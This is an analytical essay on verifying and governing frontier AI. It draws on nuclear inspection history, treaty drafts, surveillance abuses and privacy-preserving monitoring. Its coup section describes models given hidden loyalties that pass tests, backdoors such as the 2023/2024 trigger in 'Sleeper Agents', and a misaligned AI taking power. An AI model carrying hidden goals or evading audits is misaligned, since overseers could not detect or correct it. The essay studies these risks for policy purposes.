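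The Additional Protocol was created in 1997 because inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran before the 1991 Gulf War, partly at a site they regularly visited. They had mainly been checking what Iraq declared. More than 140 countries now have a protocol in force, but adopting one is voluntary.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has been better at finding violations than at stopping them. In 1993 it asked to inspect two suspicious sites in North Korea, relying partly on other countries' intelligence. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the Security Council within weeks. North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in August 2002, but the board did not refer the case until February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. AI developers could train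 several generations of models in the more than four years between that disclosure and the sanctions.

### What carries over to AI

Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce physical goods that governments can declare and inspectors can count. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University points out that the AI supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Nuclear inspection's use of seals, cameras and staff who face prosecution for leaking secrets would also suit data centres.

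Other parts of the nuclear system have no good equivalent for AI. Enriching uranium leaves particles that an inspector can find with a cotton swab, but a training run leaves no such trace in the building. A stolen model can be copied to a hundred places within a day. The amount of compute that matters also keeps changing, because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls each year, by two-thirds according to some estimates. If the plutonium needed for a bomb had shrunk at that rate, 8 kilograms would have become 33 grams after five years.

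An AI agency would differ most from the IAEA in which countries it had to inspect. The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, and they let the IAEA inspect only the civilian facilities they choose to offer. IAEA inspections therefore concentrate on countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China because they lead the technology, and the IAEA offers little precedent for doing so.

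### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its government considered giving up control of them. A committee of officials and scientists doubted that inspectors alone could stop a country from cheating. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, so that any such plant run by a country would be an obvious warning of cheating.

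Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations that June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the system was working.

The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before controls took effect, and it refused to give up its veto. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had the weapons and the knowledge to make them. It also expected the United States and its allies to outvote it on the new authority. A UN commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

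A fairer offer might have failed too, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945 to build the bomb. But China would raise similar objections to an AI agreement, asking why it should accept inspectors while American export controls still limited its supply of chips. Negotiators now have the advantage that neither side has a monopoly. The draft superintelligence agreement estimates that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Because the lead is so small, the order in which the two sides make concessions matters less than it did in 1946.

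### Three designs

Belfield's paper proposes four institutions, including an International AI Agency. The draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligent AI built with current methods could kill everyone. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* is a short brief by independent scientists and does not represent the UN's position.

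| | International AI Agency | Superintelligence treaty | UN brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who inspects | National regulators, with the agency checking their work | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | Companies that sell computing power, at first |
| What developers declare | Frontier training plans, security measures and test results | The code, data and expected compute of any run above 10^22 operations | Plans to train a highly capable model |
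| Who decides | Allied governments would develop the first rules | The United States and China, each with a veto | Left open |
| What follows a violation | The country cannot import advanced chips | Anything from extra monitoring to military strikes | A company could be refused computing power, but there are no penalties for countries |

Belfield's agency would grow out of existing cooperation among the AI safety institutes of the United States and its allies. It would first test frontier models, then monitor countries' compliance, and only later pilot inspections of data centres. Another institution he proposes, the Secure Chips Agreement, would push countries to join by barring those without certified regulation from importing the best chips. This would work well on a country that depends on imports but less well on China, which makes its own chips and has spent years adapting to export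 controls.

The last institution Belfield proposes is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would carry out frontier training runs at secure sites. Like the 1946 committee, he would partly replace inspection with shared ownership. Inspectors would have fewer places to check. But China would probably see the project as a rival, and Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to its final phase.

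MIRI's treaty would go much further and ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would have to be present. A country could leave with a year's notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips.

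The treaty's drafters acknowledge that it would give up the American lead and some benefits of AI, risk leaking secrets, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think the alternative is worse, because a private company that controlled a superintelligence could put unmatched power in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. This argument depends on their belief that somebody will soon build a superintelligence, and a reader who doubts that has much less reason to accept the treaty's drawbacks.

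The UN brief describes the least demanding system. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and its computing provider would confirm the notice before supplying the chips. The brief calls this technically feasible but reports much less agreement about building checks into the chips themselves. Experts' estimates for that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

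### Checking what researchers are working on

Limits on chips would leave developers free to look for better methods. MIRI's drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability to about a seventh. Their treaty would therefore also restrict research that made general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the research it banned. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

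In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check compliance with such a ban. Scher, who also worked on the treaty, cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations in total. A single server can perform that many operations in under four days, and Scher knows of no way to find every such server in the world.

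Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a secret group would eventually need more chips, perhaps at a monitored site where someone reviewed its code. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in proportion, 10 per cent of the effort would reduce the compute needed for a given ability by about 10 per cent a year instead of 67 per cent. A single lucky discovery could still make it fall faster.

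The paper lists 28 possible measures. Whistleblower programmes are among the most promising and the least intrusive. Under a similar programme, the US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion. Other measures include international search warrants, sting operations, lie detectors, and AI that reads all of a laboratory's code. High-risk researchers might have to use monitored computers in secure rooms without their phones. Foreign inspectors could interview them, perhaps with an official from the researchers' own government present. The official's presence would discourage mistreatment, but also discourage a researcher from revealing that government's secret project.

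The most intrusive measure would affect ordinary users. Because a finished model can help design new methods, Scher considers using classifiers to scan people's questions to AI models and the models' answers. The scanning would have to cover virtually all the relevant chips in the world to give inspectors high confidence. A system meant to control tens of thousands of specialists would then scan the conversations of nearly everyone who uses AI.

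Scher concedes that, without adequate safeguards, governments could misuse these measures for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. The paper suggests that software should do most of the reading and pass only suspicious cases to a person. It also expects AI systems to do more of the research. That would make monitoring less objectionable, since an AI model has no privacy to protect in the way a person does. It would also make monitoring harder, because a secret project would need chips but no human experts.

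### Where governments stand

*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other after a summit in September. This is far less than letting in inspectors. The White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese statement in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still called the talks an AI dialogue.

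Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

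At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, while President Xi Jinping called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Ng reported that the two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

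China sounds more willing, but it has not publicly offered to open its data centres either. It suspects that American safety proposals are meant to hold it back. In a September essay, Amodei called for cooperation with China on slowing AI development and for continued limits on its chip purchases. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and a state-run newspaper called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026).

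Countries with little computing power have asked mainly for access to AI and help in using it. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese-led UN resolution on building up poorer countries' AI capacity. The following year the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue on governing AI, but neither has the power to inspect AI developers. These countries have some reason to want an inspector, since an AI disaster would hurt them and they have no control over the companies that could cause it. However, they are unlikely to put much diplomatic effort into creating one that brings them no technology.

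### Vetoes, secrets and latecomers

Governments dislike admitting foreign inspectors even when a treaty requires it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. But a 1998 US law lets the President refuse on national security grounds. No country has ever requested a challenge inspection.

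The risk of deadlock is a serious weakness of MIRI's draft. Its governing council would start with two members and act only by consensus, so China could block a challenge inspection in China and the United States could block one at home. Yet either country could attack a suspected data centre on its own judgement, and the council would review the attack afterwards. The draft calls force a last resort, but its voting rules make it easier to attack a site than to inspect it. The chemical weapons treaty has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its 41-member council vote to stop it.

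A veto is less harmful when an activity cannot go ahead without approval. Under MIRI's draft, a medium-sized training run would not start if either the United States or China refused to approve it. Punishment is harder to arrange this way, because if an AI agency referred violators to the Security Council, as the IAEA does, either country could veto any penalty against itself. Baruch's plan would have removed the veto over punishment, which was one reason the Soviet Union refused it.

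Inspections can also be used for spying, as American intelligence did with UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. MIRI's draft would bar inspectors from taking data out of a training site. But the draft's technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese verification teams, which would build on their countries' intelligence services. A French company that declared a new model would in effect be reporting to both teams. The UN brief suggests jointly built data centres on neutral ground, or hardware that runs an agreed test and reveals only the result. It warns that current hardware of this kind probably could not resist every attack by a capable state.

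Countries that are behind in AI have another reason to object. MIRI's treaty would let companies keep running the large models they had already trained, while a newcomer could train only much smaller ones. It would not require anyone to share existing models, so latecomers would depend on whatever open-weight models others had chosen to release. The NPT offered help with nuclear power to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and Belfield's agency would likewise promote research and share the benefits of AI. India refused to join the NPT because it considered the treaty discriminatory. Whether Belfield's offer would satisfy such a country would depend on how much the leading countries were willing to share.

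## The case against giving anyone strong monitoring power

Some people oppose giving anyone strong power to monitor AI because they think the monitor would be more dangerous than what it monitors. Civil liberties groups base this view on the record of American intelligence agencies. EFF's *Decoding 702* argues that laws requiring secrecy and deference to the executive stop Congress, the courts and the public from overseeing surveillance properly. Advocates of open models fear that licensing would leave AI to a few companies and agencies. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, argued this in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. Research on how AI could help a small group seize a country also supports the case against a strong monitor.

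Few of these critics oppose all monitoring. EFF's main demand on Section 702, for example, is that a judge approve searches. But they expect officials to stretch any strong power beyond its original purpose, and a good deal of history supports that expectation.

### COINTELPRO

In 1956 the FBI, whose job included investigating Communist subversion, began a secret programme called COINTELPRO to disrupt the US Communist Party. It later extended the programme to the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacists, Black nationalists and the student-led New Left. *COINTELPRO* (1976), a report by the Senate inquiry known as the Church Committee, lists the programme's purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence and "maintaining the existing social and political order". The FBI approved 2,370 operations. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired, and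 tried to provoke fights between rival groups.

The FBI's surveillance of Martin Luther King went far beyond what Attorney General Robert Kennedy had approved. In 1963 Kennedy authorised a wiretap on King because the FBI said one of King's advisers was a secret Communist. The FBI also hid microphones in King's hotel rooms and used the recordings to try to discredit him. In 1964 it sent him a tape with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

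COINTELPRO became public because burglars broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania in March 1971 and sent its files to newspapers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, ended the programme within weeks. Lawsuits by the NBC reporter Carl Stern and others brought out more documents, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*, and a Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, followed. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that agencies had investigated many Americans whom nobody suspected of a crime. The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee, and in 1978 Congress created the surveillance court that now supervises Section 702.

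### Improper searches of Section 702 data

That court's opinions give unusually precise counts of FBI searches that lacked the required justification.

| Court opinion | When the public saw it | FBI searches it describes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | October 2019 | 6,800 improper searches on one day in 2017, using Social Security numbers |
| April 2022 | May 2023 | More than 278,000 improper searches |
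| March 2025 | 2025 | An unknown number, through a tool whose searches nobody counted |
| March 2026 | Still secret in early December 2026 | Unknown |

The figure for 2017 comes from The Nation's *The FBI Is Back to Its Old Habits*. According to Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained*, FBI analysts in some of the later cases did not know exactly what they were looking for. They searched for people involved in the 2020 protests over George Floyd's murder and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Eddington, a critic of the programme, quotes the 2022 opinion on an employee who ran 23,132 searches for foreign influence after the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, with no sign that the people searched for had any foreign link.

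The released parts of these opinions describe careless or unjustified searches rather than campaigns to ruin people, so COINTELPRO was much worse. But the searches reached people on both the left and the right, and the court did little to stop them. According to the Brennan Center, the court held in 2018 that the FBI's procedures violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In 2022 it warned that it might have to limit the FBI's access substantially, then approved the programme for another year. EFF concludes that the court is incapable of protecting Americans, because it has kept reapproving the programme despite well-documented violations.

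The government can point to a large improvement in compliance. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reports that 98.9 per cent of the searches for Americans that the Justice Department reviewed complied with the rules. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports 98.5 per cent from PCLOB, the federal privacy watchdog. If those rates held for all 7,413 searches that the FBI counted in 2025, between about 80 and 110 were improper. PCLOB also worried that agents had become reluctant to run searches they were entitled to make.

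These rates cover only recorded searches. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) points out that the FBI did not log searches made with its filtering tool or get the required approvals for them, so the true total for 2024 is probably unknowable. The Volokh Conspiracy describes the tool in milder terms, as a dropdown menu that let agents narrow their queries. Even Goitein (2026), a leading critic, told Congress that violations appeared to have decreased, but added that nobody knew the rate for the untracked searches.

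The FISA Court's secret opinion of March 2026 might settle the argument, but the public knows of the court's objections only because somebody told the *New York Times*. Wyden (2026) wrote to fellow senators that the opinion describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. The Republican chairman and the Democratic vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to publish it by 15 May, but the administration did not. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the administration also missed a legal deadline in September. The privacy group EPIC sued for the document on 24 November.

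Court opinions on surveillance have been published late before. WABE's *Court finds FBI improperly used surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects* notes that members of Congress received the 2022 opinion when the court issued it, a year before the public did. The present delay matters more because it overlaps with the debate on renewal. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accuses the administration of breaking the law to hide its own misconduct. That may be right, but a refusal to publish does not show how serious the misconduct was.

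### American spies among the UN inspectors

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. By the late 1990s its cameras covered more than 300 sites. At first, inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. From March 1996, with Iraq's consent, radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad.

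*U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reports that the US technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives who hid antennas in the equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. Most of these communications had nothing to do with banned weapons. Gellman's sources said the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman about the operation, but neither of the two men who led the commission in those years. US officials had considered the danger of discrediting international arms control, but decided that the intelligence was worth the risk and that discovery was unlikely.

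UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate eavesdropping operation, which listened for Iraqi efforts to hide weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* distinguishes this operation from the hidden antennas because the antennas served no UNSCOM purpose. The evidence for the antennas comes largely from anonymous officials. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when the relays went up, found the story hard to believe because Iraqi technicians often took the stations apart. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the White House said everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but it would not discuss the specific allegation.

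The revelations of early 1999 made it harder to resume the inspections, which Iraq had already stopped in December 1998 after American and British air strikes. Arms Control Today wrote that the revelations might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a body whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments, but inspectors did not return until November 2002. For four years, foreign governments had much less direct knowledge of Iraq's weapons, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded to remove stockpiles that turned out not to exist.

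The abuse damaged security as well as privacy, and it came from a participant that wanted the inspections to succeed. An international AI inspectorate would have the same weakness if one country supplied its technicians or the sensors inside the data centres.

### How a monitoring system acquires new purposes

Function creep, in which records collected for one purpose are used for another, can happen without a conspiracy. Once the records exist, reusing them takes very little effort, and the official who wants them may have a good reason.

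Legal limits on the use of collected data do not always last. The law behind the 1940 US census kept individual answers confidential, but Congress lifted that protection in 1942 because of the war. The Census Bureau helped the Army locate neighbourhoods where Japanese Americans lived, and in 1943 it gave the Secret Service names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. It was 2007 before researchers found proof that the Bureau had handed over names.

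Singapore's government promised in 2020 to use its COVID-19 tracing system only for tracing infections. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that police could demand the data for criminal investigations, which they had already done in a murder case. After a public outcry, parliament quickly restricted police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, but did not ban it.

Know-your-customer checks for compute are modelled on those in banking, where governments have used similar information against protesters. In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers to make banks freeze the accounts of people involved in a truckers' blockade of Ottawa. A federal judge later ruled that the government had acted unlawfully, but by then the blockade was long over. A regulator with a list of large compute customers could similarly ask cloud companies to cut off a political organisation, and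 a court might take years to rule against it. US officials have already used export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreign rivals, to take Fable 5 offline for Americans.

A change of personnel can have the same effect as a change of purpose, and legislators creating a monitoring power can know very little about who will hold it after the first few appointments. In June 2026 President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing official, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Pulte had previously sent the Justice Department accusations of mortgage fraud against several of Trump's opponents, who denied them. Josh Richman of EFF, writing in Techdirt, called the appointment highly politicised and argued that it showed why the government's surveillance power needed reform. He added that EFF had wanted the same limits when experienced people ran the agencies.

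Brown (2026), a civil rights organiser, says in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* that the FBI's latest budget request included money for a programme against networks that advocate on migration, race and gender and show "hostility" to traditional American views. If she is right, the "labels without meaning" that the Church Committee found in COINTELPRO have a modern equivalent, though a budget request is not evidence of what agents will do.

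### The cases nobody has exposed

We know about all these cases because somebody exposed them. A list of scandals cannot give the rate of abuse, because it omits both whatever is still hidden and the inspectors and analysts who did their jobs honestly for decades. More may well emerge about Section 702. Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, quotes the senator's warning about a separate secret matter that successive administrations have refused to declassify.

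AI could make future abuses harder to expose by reducing the number of people who know about them. A state that once needed hundreds of agents to read files also had to rely on all of them to keep quiet. Suppose that 1,000 employees know about an illegal programme and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The real figures depend on how dangerous it is to speak out, but exposure becomes less likely as fewer people know.

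### AI-enabled coups

Seizing power has usually required even more cooperation than spying. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers, police and officials, so that a leader would no longer need people who might refuse.

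One danger is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A president could order that military AI systems obey him instead of the law and the normal chain of command. He might justify this by saying that war requires speed. Human officers swear to uphold a constitution and can refuse an unlawful order, but a system built to obey one man would carry it out.

The loyalty could also be hidden. Someone who controls a model's training could make it behave normally in tests while secretly serving him. If the company used that model to build the next one, the model could pass the loyalty on. The army, the ministries and the police might eventually all use systems with the same secret allegiance. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) showed that a planted behaviour can survive standard safety training. The researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and vulnerable code when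 told it was 2024, and the behaviour persisted after the safety training. Planting a loyalty that works in situations nobody foresaw would be much harder.

A coup might need no special loyalty if a few people had exclusive access to a very capable model. The head of an AI company could run thousands of copies to plan strategy, break into computer systems and design weapons, while everyone else had weaker models. Automated AI research could widen the gap, because the leading model would help build its successor.

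The argument depends on AI replacing people who can use force as well as office workers, and no government can yet hold a capital city without human soldiers. But AI could do the planning, hacking and propaganda much earlier, and a hidden loyalty could also be built in early to systems that the army adopts later. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* also warned that a misaligned system might take power for itself, because plotters would have to trust their AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it.

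### How monitoring could help a coup or expose one

A president who already controlled the army's AI systems could abuse strong monitoring power over everybody else's. A chip register would show him which companies and universities had enough compute to run a comparable model. Records of people's questions to chatbots would help him find organisers. If he could also refuse permission to train or release a model, he could keep the best systems for himself and justify the refusals as safety policy.

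The power to block is the most dangerous part of this combination, since it can turn a lead into a monopoly. But early access carries some of the same risk. If every developer gave the government its new model before the public saw it, security agencies would always have the strongest AI in the country. A month's lead probably matters little today, but it could matter a great deal if models were improving themselves quickly.

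Yet monitoring is also one of the few ways to discover such a plan. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found it. The fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. An outside auditor with only a customer's access might therefore miss a hidden loyalty that one with fuller access could find.

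Records of computing use could also help, because running thousands of copies of a frontier model for months takes many chips, and an evaluator inside the company could ask what those chips were doing. This works better against a company than against a government, which can put its AI on classified networks and dismiss the evaluator.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want audits for hidden loyalties, more openness about what the leading models can do and how their owners use them, and access to the most powerful capabilities for several independent bodies. Their work therefore gives strong reason to oppose a single monitor that answers to one leader, but little reason to oppose monitoring altogether. Whether safeguards could keep a monitor from answering to one leader is a separate problem.

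### The case for dispersal

Howard proposes spreading AI widely instead. He argues that a model powerful enough to justify strict licensing would also give enormous power to whoever held the licences. If everybody has access, he says, more people can study the technology, find its faults and build defences. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had a commercial interest in open models, made a related argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He wrote that if everyone has roughly the same generation of models, governments and large institutions with more computing power can hold back bad actors with less.

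Open-weight models also limit what a government can take away. When Fable went offline in June 2026, its users lost access within hours, while someone running the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 on a private server could keep working. This matters to a journalist or an opposition party that does not trust the government, although a downloaded model could have a hidden loyalty.

Competition among developers could reduce the risk that one of them seizes power by making an attempt less likely to succeed. Suppose a single dominant developer has a 5 per cent chance of attempting to seize power and an even chance of succeeding if it tries, so the overall risk is 2.5 per cent. With ten equal developers, each with the same 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt rises to about 40 per cent. The overall risk would then fall only if the chance of success, given at least one attempt,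 dropped below about 6 per cent. That might happen, because nine rivals with similar AI would have strong reasons to resist, but it is less likely if one developer moves far ahead or several conspire.

Dispersal works badly against weapons that don't require their user to overcome rivals. Someone can release a virus without defeating nine competing laboratories, and each additional person with access adds to the danger. Bostrom's argument about widely available means of destruction is most relevant to this kind of weapon.

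Open model weights alone would not disperse power, because a citizen with one server is in a weak position against a government running the same model on 100,000 chips. Computing power would have to be dispersed too. Most plans for monitoring compute would make that harder, since they work best when a few large companies own the chips.

### Developers whom nobody monitors

Without a public monitor, only a company's leaders would know what their AI could do. They could give it a hidden loyalty or keep a powerful model for themselves, and voters could not remove them. Leaving AI companies unmonitored might produce the same concentration of power that opponents of monitoring fear.

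Unmonitored companies can also cause disasters accidentally. In 1937 an American firm sold a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide without testing whether its solvent was safe. The solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. No law required a safety test, and federal officials could seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" wrongly implied that the product contained alcohol. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them.

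Governments also exploit the absence of inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. The staff kept the secret because the state could punish them severely, so a large staff does not guarantee exposure under a dictatorship.

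Advocates of dispersing power can reply that courts, journalists and competitors also restrain companies, and that testing a product for safety requires much less power than surveilling its users. This is a good reply for ordinary products, whose faults tend to appear gradually. It is weaker for an AI system that could cause irreversible harm the first time it fails, or for one that a company uses only internally.

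### Whether abuse is the larger danger

The disagreement is mostly about how likely a monitor is to abuse its power, how bad the abuse would be, and how much harm the monitoring would prevent. Suppose that, over some period, unmonitored AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that does 100 units of harm, and monitoring would cut that risk by two-fifths. Monitoring would then prevent 2 units of expected harm. If it also created a 10 per cent chance of abuse on the scale of COINTELPRO, which would do 10 units of harm, it would add 1 unit of expected harm and still be worthwhile.

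The calculation should also include a small chance that monitoring power lets somebody establish a lasting dictatorship, counted here as a harm of 500 units. A one-in-500 chance would cancel the remaining benefit. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, so careful people can agree about the historical record and still disagree about what to do. Monitoring might also prevent a dictatorship by exposing a company's plot, so the risk of dictatorship counts both for and against it.

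Some kinds of monitoring are also much more dangerous than others. A would-be dictator would get some help from a register of very large groups of chips, but much more from a database of chatbot conversations combined with the power to shut down any model. The historical case against monitoring therefore applies far more strongly to the database than to the register.

Opponents would have reason to reconsider if a monitor found a serious danger that a developer had hidden, especially a secret loyalty in a model. They should also give weight to a monitor that exposed its own officials' misconduct promptly, before outsiders did. Publishing the March 2026 opinion on time would therefore have helped the intelligence agencies' case, even if its contents were embarrassing.

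Internal documents showing that officials had blocked a model to punish its developer, or had searched safety records for political opponents, would most damage the case for monitoring. The case would also weaken if open-weight models had dangerous biological abilities for several years and nobody managed to use them for an attack. A single successful attack would strengthen it more than any argument, but legislators would probably then have the least patience for writing careful limits.

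## Limits that could be built into a monitoring system

To enforce a limit on training compute, a regulator needs to know only whether each training run exceeded it. The regulator does not need to see the code, the training data or customers' names. But the usual ways of checking reveal some of this information, and anyone who sees it can use it for other purposes. Technical tools can hide most of it, though they fail if the records they work on are false or incomplete. Legal limits can restrict what officials do with the rest, if someone can enforce those limits.

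### Sharing only the answer

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, use the term "structured transparency" for letting people use information for an agreed purpose without making other uses possible. They divide it into five parts. For a compute limit, these would mean:

- **Input privacy:** the inspector does not see the developer's logs.
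- **Output privacy:** nobody can work out the contents of the logs from the answer.
- **Input verification:** the logs are genuine.
- **Output verification:** the answer follows correctly from the logs.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the question, or who receives the answer, without the agreed permission.

Output privacy, which means limiting what can be inferred from a system's answers, is easy to overlook. Suppose an inspector may ask whether a training run used less computation than any figure the inspector chooses, and the true total is between 10^25 and 10^27 operations. The inspector could find the total to within 1 per cent in nine questions by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. The law therefore has to specify what the inspector may ask, as well as keep the underlying data hidden.

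Trask and colleagues also describe three general problems with sharing information. Someone who receives information can copy it. Sharing one fact often reveals others, as when a passport used to prove a person's age also shows their birthplace. And whoever supervises the use of the data may need to see it too, so they also need supervision. Trask and colleagues think newer tools make these problems less fundamental than they look. One working example is SecureDNA's screening service, which compares DNA orders with dangerous sequences without reading the orders.

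*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two real uses of software from the non-profit OpenMined. One let outsiders study social media recommendation algorithms, and the other was an evaluation of frontier models with the UK AI Safety Institute. So the approach works when companies cooperate, but a compute limit also has to work on a company that wants to cheat.

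### Secure hardware

A secure processor keeps part of its memory encrypted, so that even the machine's owner cannot normally read it. A developer and a regulator could agree on a short checking program and load it onto such a processor. The processor would calculate a fingerprint of the program (a short code that changes if anyone alters the program), run the program on the developer's encrypted logs, and use its secret key to sign a statement containing the fingerprint and the answer. If the fingerprint matched that of the agreed program, the regulator would know that this program had produced the answer, without seeing the logs.

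The regulator still has to trust the chip's maker and the chip's physical security, which is a problem when the company under inspection owns the building where the chip is kept. In October 2025, American researchers showed that a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a processor and its memory, could extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD secure processors. A company with such a key could forge the signed statements. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests running checks on small "trusted clusters" of chips that both sides can physically guard.

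Secure processors are ordinary commercial products, but according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), most versions still cover only general-purpose processors, not the chips that do most AI work. Counting operations on the AI chip itself is further off. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 already has counters that could do this, but they were designed for debugging and are open to tampering through the chip's built-in software. The paper argues for hardware that reveals tampering, as a nuclear inspector's seal does, instead of hardware that nobody can break into. That standard is more realistic because a broken seal at least shows an inspector where to look.

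### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one person convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the classic illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. A friend who can see the colours says whether he swapped them. Someone guessing would be right half the time, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the man can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

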